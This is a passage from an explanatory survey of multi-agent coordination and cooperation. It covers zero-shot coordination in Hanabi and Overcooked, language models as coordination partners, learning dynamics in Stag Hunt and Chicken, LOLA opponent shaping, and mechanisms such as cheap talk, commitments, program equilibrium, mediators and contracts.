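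With a high enough entropy coefficient, an agent never becomes confident enough in an arbitrary convention for its partner to build on it. Forkel and colleagues prove that in an idealised setting all training runs then reach the same policy, which treats equivalent actions alike but may be a poor one. In their example game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob, behind a wall, has to name it for 10 points, or −10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, remove the wall for a penalty, or end the game and earn 1 point. The light's meaning is arbitrary, so with a stranger she should remove the wall as long as the penalty is less than 9. When the penalty is 3, high entropy leads the agents to this solution. When it is 8, Alice ends the game instead. Removing the wall would earn 2 points if Bob answered correctly, but if his errors are wrong guesses, it beats ending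 the game only when he is right more than 95 per cent of the time, and high entropy makes him less reliable than that. The climbing game has the same problem. In Yokai, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the coefficient was so high that the agents learned very little.

Overcooked is a video game in which chefs share a kitchen, fill pots with ingredients and serve soup. It tests whether agents can divide work and keep out of each other's way. Forkel and colleagues tried five standard kitchens and found that cross-play could keep improving as the coefficient rose to 0.5, five times the highest value they knew of in earlier work. An agent can also score poorly in Overcooked because a new partner leads it into parts of the kitchen or sequences of events that it never encountered in training, which is a simpler cause than incompatible conventions.

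Agents that play well with copies of one algorithm may not play well with people. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained stand-ins for human players on more than 100,000 two-player Hanabi games from a website, then paired other agents with these stand-ins.

| Agent | Average score with human stand-ins, two players |
|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 |
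| Agent trained to partner an imitation of human play | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human players' conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 |

The stand-ins averaged 22.76 with one another. Off-Belief Learning came closest to that score without using any human games. It trains agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys only what it literally reveals about the cards. This probably makes the agents easier for people to understand. Other-Play rules out arbitrary choices between equivalent conventions, but the remaining policy may still be unlike anything a person would do. The stand-ins all learned from one online community, so results with people from elsewhere could differ.

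### Language models as partners

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training for Hanabi. With two players, its median score was 0, so at least half of those games ended in failure. With three players, it averaged 14.62, higher than the other agents restricted to the challenge's small set of human games, but Off-Belief Learning was not included in that test. Dizdarević and colleagues ran only 100 games with the model, compared with 1,000 for the other agents.

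*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar et al., 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. The best, which included o3 and Grok-3-mini, averaged about 15 to 18 points when the prompt listed what each player could deduce about their cards. These scores would be lower under the usual rule, because teams that made too many mistakes kept their points. When the models had to keep track of the deductions themselves, o3's score fell by about 1.2 points and o4-mini's by about 3.7. Part of the gap between language models and specialised agents therefore comes from trouble keeping track of deductions rather than from misunderstanding a partner.

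In a limited cross-play test, Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini agent into teams of o4-mini agents. The two models averaged 14.9 and 11.3 in teams of their own copies, and the mixed teams scored in between. Ordinary self-play agents often do far worse with unfamiliar partners than with their own. Language models may avoid this drop because their training text describes the same human conventions, but results from one pair of models are weak evidence.

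*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) reports such a collapse in a much simpler task. Language models played the cat-and-dog game with a wall that cost 5 points, so two strangers could guarantee themselves 5 points. Most pairs of different models scored well below that. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognized that the light had no agreed meaning but still used "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Gemini 3 Pro did well with its own copies because it always used the same convention, and a self-play test would reward that consistency.

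Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy could make it do worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time without this information, but only about 5 per cent of the time with it. The rest of the time it turned the light on whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Newer models were not consistently better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution without help.

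Language models can also use words to coordinate, but words can lead them to disagree. In one game, the agents had to pick the same lever. One lever had a slightly higher payoff than the others, and a different one had a big red arrow beside it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its runs. Either rule would work if both players used it. In a small version of Hanabi, many failures happened when a player took a hint as a signal to play the card, but the partner had not meant it that way.

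Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their agents a shared set of general principles, much as Other-Play relies on developers sharing a training method. They first instructed models to avoid any convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one. With this instruction, models consistently removed the wall and earned 5 points. The instruction reduced coordination failures in six of nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2, but it helped much less when models had to write a complete program in advance to play the game.

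The same principle can make agents too cautious when they meet more than once. In a ten-round version of the game, paying to reveal the answer every time earns 50 points. If Bob instead guesses what the first signal means, he earns 0 on average in that round, but both players learn from the result which meaning to use. They can then earn 10 points in each of the other nine rounds, for an average total of 90. Models that followed the principle kept paying to reveal the answer.

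## Learning when each agent has its own reward

When each agent learns from its own reward, learning can lead to an outcome that is good for one agent and bad for another. Agents that share a reward all gain from the same outcomes, though they too may coordinate badly.

### Two learners in the Stag Hunt and in Chicken

Suppose two hunters repeatedly play the earlier Stag Hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. One hunts stag with probability p and the other with probability q. The first hunter's average payoff is

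V₁ = 2 − 2p + q + 3pq.

In gradient learning, each agent changes its own probability in the direction that raises its own payoff, at a speed equal to the slope of that payoff. The slope is 3q − 2 for the first hunter and 3p − 2 for the second, so p + q rises when it is above 4/3 and falls when it is below. Hunters who start at 0.9 and 0.5 both end up hunting stag, although the first hunter's probability of doing so initially falls. Hunters who both start at 0.6 end up hunting hare.

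If the starting probabilities are random, hunters that use gradient learning both learn to hunt stag in 22 per cent of cases. The replicator equation, with a separate population for each hunter, gives 26 per cent. If the stag is worth 6 instead of 4, the figure for gradient learning rises to 68 per cent. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) uses a much riskier Stag Hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and a loss of 10 for hunting stag alone. Gradient learners would reach the stag equilibrium of that game from only 1.4 per cent of starting points.

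The outcome also depends on the learning algorithm. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) compared several algorithms on a Stag Hunt with a tipping point of 1/2. Three reached the stag equilibrium in all 30 runs, but the others did not reach it consistently.

*Learning coordination through new actions* (2023) proposes giving only one player a third action. For example, suppose one hunter can also hunt partridge, which earns 2.7 whatever the partner does. Hare is then never this hunter's best choice, so the hunter learns to avoid it. If stag earns the partner more than hare when the first hunter hunts partridge, the partner learns to hunt stag. The first hunter then switches from partridge to stag, which now earns 4 instead of 2.7.

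In Chicken, learning widens the gap between p and q. For the two drivers in the snowdrift (R = 3, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 0), the slopes are 2 − 3q and 2 − 3p, exactly the reverse of the hunters'. If one driver starts by digging with probability 0.60 and the other with probability 0.62, the second ends up always digging and gets 2, while the first always waits and gets 4. Pairs of learners in the Honey-Jar Game diverged in much the same way, with one taking nearly everything.

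The mixture in which drivers dig two-thirds of the time was stable in a large population because everyone met partners from the same pool. Two separate learners can specialize, and a tiny difference at the start then determines which one digs.

### Cooperation as a policy

Hunting stag is a single choice in these games, but real hunters must learn how to catch a stag. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies tasks in which cooperating and defecting are policies that agents follow over many steps. Its model resembles the team model in the last section, except that each agent has its own reward. A task is a sequential social dilemma if the long-run payoffs of its cooperative and defecting policies meet the conditions R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either greed or fear.

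In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples that grow back after a fixed time. Each can also fire a beam, and an agent that is hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Firing earns no direct reward, but it can leave the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce and when hit agents stayed out of the game for longer.

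In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are in range. Increasing this distance or the bonus for hunting together led to more joint captures. The wolves learned to cooperate either by meeting before the hunt or by having one find the prey and wait for the other.

Leibo and colleagues then estimated which two-by-two game each environment contained:

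1. They trained some agents in conditions that encouraged cooperation, such as plentiful apples, and others in conditions that encouraged defection.
2. They classified the resulting policies as cooperative or defecting.
3. They paired these policies in every combination and let them play in the environment of interest.
4. They averaged the rewards to estimate R, S, T and P.

Most versions of Gathering that were social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, because agents had two reasons to be aggressive. One was greed, since an agent could gain by removing a peaceful rival. The other was fear, since a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got time alone, while two aggressive agents took turns removing each other and each got some. Depending on its settings, Wolfpack could be a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or a Stag Hunt.

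What agents learned depended on the size of their neural networks as well as the payoffs. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of each skill, arguing that hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples and that hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

In both of these games, agents that cared more about the future defected more, although in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma such patience makes cooperation easier to sustain. In Gathering, they probably defected more because firing takes time and brings apples only later.

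The estimated payoffs describe only the policies that the researchers put in the table. A policy outside the table, such as firing only when fired upon, could give the rival a reason to remain peaceful. Sorting policies into two groups also hides any that fall between them.

### Schelling diagrams for larger groups

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with many players. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses Schelling diagrams instead. These plot one player's payoff for cooperating and for defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. The table gives the points on these diagrams for two of the earlier four-player games, with c = 1.

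| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag Hunt (b = 3, w = 1.2): contribute** | −0.25 | 0.65 | 1.73 | 3.03 |
| **Stag Hunt: hold back** | 0 | 0.75 | 1.65 | 2.73 |
| **Chicken (b = 6, w = 0.5): contribute** | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| **Chicken: hold back** | 0 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.63 |

Defecting gives an agent a higher reward out of fear at the left of the diagram, where few others cooperate, and out of greed at the right, where many do. The curves cross where the better action changes. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the curve for defecting is higher throughout.

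Hughes and colleagues estimated such diagrams for two games with five agents each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that agents have stripped bare. To plot the curves, the researchers forced some agents to cooperate or defect, for example by removing their ability to clean. Both games met the conditions for a social dilemma.

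Ordinary learners did badly in both games, partly because defection brings apples at once while the damage comes later. Hughes and colleagues therefore lowered an agent's reward whenever its recent earnings differed from the others'. Penalizing agents for being ahead worked best in Cleanup, because it reduced a free rider's reward immediately. In Harvest, the penalty that worked best was for being behind, even when it applied to only one agent in five. That agent learned to fine those who took too much.

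### A Stag Hunt that agents fail to learn

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) put two agents on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Each agent earned 25 if they reached the stag together, but an agent that reached it alone lost 1. Reaching a plant earned 2. The researchers created eight versions by varying whether the agents' starting positions, the stag's starting position and the stag's movement were random. When its movement wasn't random, the stag walked toward the nearest agent.

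In five versions, agents that learned separately often hunted together. In the other three, where the stag moved at random, they almost always ended up foraging, even with longer training and different settings.

The same agents could learn to hunt if they started with an easier task. Yasir and colleagues first removed the reward for foraging and penalized agents 0.5 for every step. When they restored the original rewards, the agents still hunted often. The researchers then paired these agents with the foragers to estimate payoffs for the three difficult versions. The last column gives the tipping point implied by these payoffs.

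| What was random | R | S | T | P | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag's movement | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| Stag's movement, agents' starts | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 0.14 |
| All three features | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.19 |

Yasir and colleagues describe foraging as the risk-dominant equilibrium, but hunting is risk-dominant under the usual definition. With the original rewards, hunting earns 12 on average against a partner equally likely to hunt or forage, and foraging earns 2. The estimated tipping points are also far below one half.

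A better explanation is that the agents rarely discover joint hunting. Agents that move almost at random seldom reach a wandering stag at the same time, but either can easily find a plant alone. In a separate test, a single policy that controlled both agents and maximized their combined reward had trouble with the same three versions, even though it faced no conflict of interest.

Yasir and colleagues attribute the failures to growing complexity. But agents learned to hunt when the stag's starting position and movement were both random, and didn't when only its movement was random, so the number of random features doesn't fully explain the failures.

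### Shaping what the other agent learns

Gradient learners treat their partner's behaviour as fixed, even though the partner is learning too. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that takes the partner's next learning step into account.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, such as p and q above. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA assumes that the partner is about to move by Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of the step, and tries to raise

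V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).

Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, agent 1 can influence what the partner learns. For small steps, LOLA changes θ₁ in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The added term multiplies how much agent 1 benefits from a change in the partner's policy by how much agent 1 can affect the direction of that change. In a one-round game, the second factor is R + P − S − T. It is 3 for the two hunters, −3 for the two drivers, and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0.

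In the Stag Hunt, LOLA makes each agent hunt stag more often, because this teaches the other agent that hunting stag is rewarding. With η = 0.3, two LOLA agents that start with the same probability of hunting stag learn to hunt stag if that probability is above 0.19, while ordinary learners need it to be above 0.67.

In Chicken, LOLA makes a driver dig less, because this teaches the other driver to dig. If both start with a 0.5 probability of digging and only one uses LOLA, that driver ends up never digging and gets a payoff of 4. If both use LOLA, neither ends up digging and both get nothing. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA's behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes that the other is an ordinary learner that it can shape without having to adapt in return.

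COLA, a successor to LOLA, is meant to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor, Stable Opponent Shaping, which blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has convergence guarantees.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the added term is zero, because nothing an agent does changes how much its partner gains by defecting. If the game is repeated, an agent can respond to the previous round, and a partner who meets reciprocity may learn that cooperation pays. Foerster and colleagues let each agent learn five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They used a discount factor of 0.96 and the payoffs above, minus 3. With the 3 added back, the results were:

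| Pair | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 1.02 each |
| One LOLA, one ordinary learner | 1.72 for LOLA, 1.46 for the other |
| Two LOLA agents | 1.94 each |

LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for ordinary learners. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. An agent that anticipated LOLA's learning step gained nothing by doing so.

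These agents could see each other's exact policies and payoffs, which rivals would rarely reveal. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where an agent earns 1 for any coin it collects, but its partner loses 2 if the coin was the partner's colour. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour, falling to about 60 per cent when they had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour. Ordinary learners collected coins regardless of colour. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies opponent shaping to language models in four repeated games, including Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

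### When agents disagree about what is fair

The usual Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate, so agents from different training runs tend to agree on it. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) found that separately trained LOLA agents cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but often failed to cooperate in an asymmetric Battle of the Sexes. In that game, each player chooses B or S. If both choose B, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

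A welfare function scores an outcome by combining the players' payoffs. Three reasonable ones disagree about this game:

| Welfare function | Both choose B | Both choose S | Shared coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Lower payoff | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Product of payoffs | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

In a symmetric game, a fair coin toss between the two equilibria satisfies every welfare function that treats the players alike, but in this asymmetric game it satisfies only the product of their payoffs. Two developers could each train an agent to pursue an outcome they consider fair, and both agents could still get nothing when they play each other. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

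To test it in a richer environment, they modified the Coin Game. Both players must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and one of them benefits more. Each player can also collect disagreement coins of their own colour without the other's help. The players' total reward is highest if they collect only cooperation coins, but letting the disadvantaged player sometimes take a disagreement coin makes the outcome more equal.

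The agents followed a version of tit-for-tat that cooperated according to a chosen welfare function and punished departures from it. One function was the sum of payoffs, and the other subtracted a penalty for inequality. The researchers also tried a flexible agent that switched functions if its partner seemed to be following the other one, and punished only behaviour that fitted neither. In the table, 1 means the best outcome under at least one of the two functions, and 0 means that cooperation failed.

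| Player 1's agent | Player 2 uses sum | Player 2 dislikes inequality | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Dislikes inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same disagreement gave a score of 0.12 when the disadvantaged player disliked inequality and its partner used the sum, and 0.92 when the functions were reversed. A likely reason is that the disadvantaged player takes disagreement coins in the first case, which its partner punishes as defection. In the second case, the disadvantaged player never takes these coins, so its partner has nothing to punish.

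Making either agent flexible raised the lowest score from 0.12 to at least 0.69, but a flexible agent is easy to exploit. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, if player 1's agent always insists on B, a flexible player 2 will give way and get 1 instead of 2. To give player 1 no reason to insist, player 2's agent must keep player 1 from earning more than 2 by insisting. Likewise, player 1's agent must keep player 2 from earning more than 1 by insisting on S. If both insist, they therefore get at most 3 in total, although either equilibrium would give them at least 4. Each developer would prefer the other to build the flexible agent, so the developers also face a coordination problem.

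The remedy also requires agents to know each other's payoffs and to include their partner's idea of fairness among the welfare functions they consider. The experiment was an easy test of flexibility because agents had only two welfare functions to choose from.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, has more than 50 environments, including versions of Cleanup, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Agents first train together in an environment. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes how researchers then test them in the same environment with both familiar and unfamiliar agents. The agents under evaluation are called residents when they make up most of the group, and visitors when most of the group are strangers.

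An agent can score highly without cooperating. A visiting driver who always waits gets 4 when the locals always dig, while a visitor who helps gets only 3. But if most drivers always wait, they usually meet one another and get nothing. The resident tests can therefore reveal a policy that does well only by exploiting others.

Twenty-three teams entered a contest based on Melting Pot, and the final round used 51 scenarios they had not seen. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated the entries' cooperative abilities by comparing their scores with the abilities each scenario required. The top entries were more likely to do well where cooperation was unnecessary, and some lower-scoring entries appeared to cooperate better. The winner reportedly used rules written for particular environments.

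Tešić and colleagues suggest that some teams may have deliberately targeted scenarios where cooperation helped little. Their results fit this explanation but do not show that the teams did this on purpose. The ability estimates also depend on how well people labelled each scenario's demands, and the researchers recommend improving those labels.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) uses residents and visitors to test language-model agents. It varies both the environment and the partners, so rules written for particular environments, like those of the Melting Pot winner, would be of little use.

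## Messages, commitments, mediators and payments

When agents fail to cooperate, their designers can change the game rather than the agents, by letting them exchange messages, commit to an action, delegate the decision to a mediator or pay one another. Messages change only what the agents expect of each other, while payments change the payoffs of their actions. The right mechanism depends on why cooperation fails, and one that solves the Stag Hunt can make outcomes worse in Chicken.

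### Is a promise worth anything?

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it costs nothing and nobody can enforce it. Suppose one of the two hunters in the running Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0) says "I will hunt stag." The listener should hunt stag if the speaker is more than two-thirds likely to keep the promise. Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that such a promise carries no information. A speaker who plans to hunt hare gets 3 if the listener hunts stag and 2 if not, and so would make the same promise.

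Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, apply two tests to a message. It is self-committing if a speaker who expects others to believe it does best by carrying it out. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. Here are the results for the games in earlier sections:

| Game and message | Self-committing | Self-signaling |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes: "I'm going to my favourite event" | Yes | Yes |
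| Stag Hunt: "I will hunt stag" | Yes | No |
| Chicken: "I will wait in the car" | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: "I will cooperate" | No | No |

Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's objection forceful but suspect that talk would still help the hunters. A speaker who promises to hunt stag and expects to be believed gets 4 by keeping the promise and only 3 by breaking it. Speakers have reason to lie only if they have already decided to hunt hare or doubt that the promise will persuade the listener. Trust and distrust can therefore each sustain themselves, and theory alone doesn't determine which will prevail. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that it may matter whether speakers choose their action before or after they speak.

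### Experiments with messages

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, had people play a Stag Hunt for 22 rounds. In the last 11 rounds, both players hunted stag 0 per cent of the time without messages, 53 per cent when one player could send a message, and 90 per cent when both could. The experiment didn't test Aumann's objection, because the payoff for hare was 800 whatever the partner did, so a hare hunter had nothing to gain from lying.

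*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) used payoffs that gave hare hunters a reason to lie. Students played ten rounds with changing partners, and one player in each pair could send a written message. The table shows the version of the game in which Charness tried all three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Senders who said "stag" | Both hunted stag |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 13% |
| Message, then action | 95% | 88% |
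| Action, then message | 82% | 38% |

Across all three versions of the payoffs, the efficient outcome occurred 16 per cent of the time without messages and 86 per cent of the time when the message came before the action. A general reluctance to break promises can't explain the increase, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma that Charness ran as a control, 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate but kept only 7 of their 71 promises.

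Choosing the action before the message made promises less reliable, as Farrell had suggested, even though it did not change the game's payoffs. The size of this effect is uncertain because only six groups played in that order. Two hunted stag almost throughout, two soon settled on hare, and two remained mixed.

Another experiment that Charness cites, where both players sent messages, gives Aumann's objection more support. After both had said "stag", people hunted stag 96 per cent of the time with the payoffs that Cooper and colleagues had used, but only 50 per cent of the time when hare hunters could gain from lying. The second game was also slightly riskier, with a tipping point of 7/8 instead of 4/5. When Charness tried the riskier game with one-way written messages, both players hunted stag 84 per cent of the time, and nobody has a firm explanation for the difference. A motive to lie seems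 able to weaken promises without making them worthless.

### Who should speak?

Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* explains the value of messages by modelling players who reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest players act at random and announce their choice truthfully. Players one step up expect partners like these, so they believe what they hear. In a stag hunt, a speaker two steps up expects the listener to believe "stag", and so announces it and plays it. The message helps because it reassures a listener who would otherwise play safe.

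In Chicken, the same reassurance can lead the listener to defect. With Aumann's payoffs from earlier (R = 6, S = 2, T = 7, P = 0), cooperating against a partner who acts at random earns 4 on average, and defecting earns 3.5. Two players who reason one step therefore both cooperate without messages and get 6 each. If one of them can send a message, that player truthfully announces cooperation and the listener defects, which lowers their average payoff to 4.5. Ellingsen and Östling prove that messages reduce average payoffs in some versions of Chicken, depending on the payoffs and on how many steps the players reason.

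Letting both players speak causes a different problem in Battle of the Sexes, because each can announce their own favourite. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, describes Farrell's model of this. In each round of talk, both players announce a plan at the same time. They follow the first pair of plans that fit together, and if they run out of rounds, they play the mixed equilibrium. For the two friends with h = 2 and l = 1, this gives:

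| Rounds of talk | Chance that each insists at the start | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.996 |
| Unlimited | Approaches 100% | Approaches 1 |

When more rounds remain, a clash matters less, so each friend holds out longer. Even if they can talk endlessly, the friends get no more on average than they would by giving way. If only one friend speaks, one gets 2 and the other gets 1, an average of 1.5.

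Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) found in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* that messages made coordination more frequent. Farrell and Rabin report that two-way messages seemed much less effective in this game than one-way messages, the reverse of the result in the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can reassure each other by both saying "stag", but in the Battle of the Sexes both players may insist on their own preferred outcome and still not know which one to choose.

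### Moving first

A player can replace a promise with a commitment, an action or rule that they fix in advance and can't take back. The simplest commitment is to move first and let the other player see the move. Backward induction predicts the result by finding the second player's best reply to each action, then the first player's best action given those replies.

| Game | First player's action | Second player's best reply | Payoffs (first, second) |
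|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag Hunt** | Stag | Stag | 4, 4 |
| | Hare | Hare | 2, 2 |
| **Chicken** | Dig | Wait | 2, 4 |
| | Wait | Dig | 4, 2 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 3 |
| | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |

If the hunters in the Stag Hunt move in turn, the first chooses stag, the second sees this and does the same, and both get 4. Neither has to trust a promise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players still defect when they move in turn.

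In the snowdrift version of Chicken, the driver who moves first waits and gets 4, so the other digs and gets 2. Their total of 6 is more than the 5.33 they would average in the mixed equilibrium, but the second driver gets less than the 2.67 each would average there. In Battle of the Sexes, the friend who moves second also gets the smaller payoff, 1, but this is more than the 2/3 from the mixed equilibrium.

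A fixed order works well in the Volunteer's Dilemma. When ten people decide in turn and can see earlier choices, the last will volunteer if nobody else has, so the other nine abstain. With b = 4 and c = 1, the last person gets 3, the same as in the mixed equilibrium, and everyone else gets 4.

It must be clear who commits first, though. Suppose both drivers can commit to waiting, for instance by throwing away their shovels, and must decide at the same moment whether to do so. If both commit, the road stays blocked and both get 0, the worst outcome in the game. If only one does, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 2. If neither does, they play the original game and average 2.67. The choice of whether to commit is then another game of Chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each driver commits 40 per cent of the time and averages 2.4, so both would be better off if neither could commit. Two hunters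 who simultaneously commit to stag get 4 each, so they don't have this problem.

### Commitments that depend on the other player

To give the other player a reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player needs to commit to a rule such as "I will cooperate if you do." If the other player moves first and knows that the rule is binding, they earn 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If both players try to use such a rule at once, each one's action depends on the other's, and the rules alone don't determine what either player does.

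Moshe Tennenholtz resolved this circularity in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a computer program that reads both programs' code and then chooses an action. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both players then get 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any combination of strategies, pure or mixed, that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold them to.

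Comparing programs by their text is fragile, because a single extra space makes two programs count as different. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this mistake returns both players to a payoff of 1. In the snowdrift game, the equivalent program digs if the texts match and waits otherwise, so a stray space makes both drivers wait and get 0.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes programs that can cooperate without having identical code. One of them cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs simulate each other until one simulation cooperates outright. Each earlier simulation then copies that move, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects against this one earns 1 + 2ε on average, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if ε is below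 one half.

Programs that read each other's code can support many outcomes, including unequal ones, so their developers still have to agree on which one to aim for. The developers must also be sure that the code their programs read is the code that will run.

### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator can make conditional commitments for players who cannot inspect each other's code. Tewolde and colleagues study mediators that follow a plan everyone knows in advance and choose actions for the players who delegate to them. These mediators carry out the actions they choose, whereas the mediator in Aumann's Chicken example only recommended actions.

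In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. The row player's payoffs are then:

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting and is better if the other player delegates too. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but neither player risks anything by switching to delegation. The same plan works in the Stag Hunt, where the mediator would hunt hare if only one player delegated.

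In Chicken, protecting a lone delegator conflicts with encouraging the other driver to delegate. If the mediator digs for a lone delegator, that driver gets at least 2, but the other driver can stay out, wait and get 4. If the mediator waits instead, staying out earns at most 2, which is less than the 3 each driver gets when both delegate. But if the driver who stays out also waits, both get 0, the worst outcome. This conflict doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt, because the action that punishes an outsider also protects the delegator.

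With more than two players, the outcome depends on how many must delegate before the mediator contributes. In the three-player public goods game with α = 1.8, if the mediator contributes on behalf of any two players who delegate, the third has a reason to stay out. Requiring all three to delegate removes this temptation, but then any one player can block the arrangement by not delegating.

### Contracts that change the game

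In a contract, the players agree to transfers that depend on their actions. The transfers sum to zero, so they move reward between players without creating any. If a player who defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator t, then T falls by t and S rises by t, so greed and fear both fall by t.

The effect depends on whether greed or fear was larger. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with complementary contributions, contributing costs 2 and each player receives a benefit of 1 from one contribution and 2.5 from two, so greed is 0.5 and fear is 1.

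| Payment t | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | Stag Hunt |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | Harmony |

A payment of 1.25 makes cooperation dominant. A payment of 0.75 removes greed but not fear, so the players still need some confidence in each other. If each can deposit only 0.75, this may be the best they can do. With this payment, a promise to cooperate is self-committing, so talking may give them that confidence. If greed were larger than fear, an intermediate payment would produce Chicken, where talk is less reliable. In a donation game, greed and fear are equal, so any payment above c makes cooperation dominant and no payment of this kind can produce a Stag Hunt.

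If everyone cooperates, nobody pays anything. But someone must still be able to observe the actions and collect from a defector.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some combination of actions gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, mediators can sustain those payoffs in equilibrium, and so can contracts. The theorem does not guarantee that players will reach that equilibrium, and bad equilibria may remain.

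If a prize is indivisible, the party that gets it must have enough of something else, such as money, to compensate the other. In the earlier territorial dispute, the land was worth 100 to each state, and A expected 45 from war and B 25. If A takes the land, it must pay B between 25 and 55 for both to prefer the deal to war. If A can raise only 20, it can't pay B enough to prevent war, even though the land is worth far more than that. B must also receive the money before giving up its ability to fight, or have some other guarantee that A will pay.

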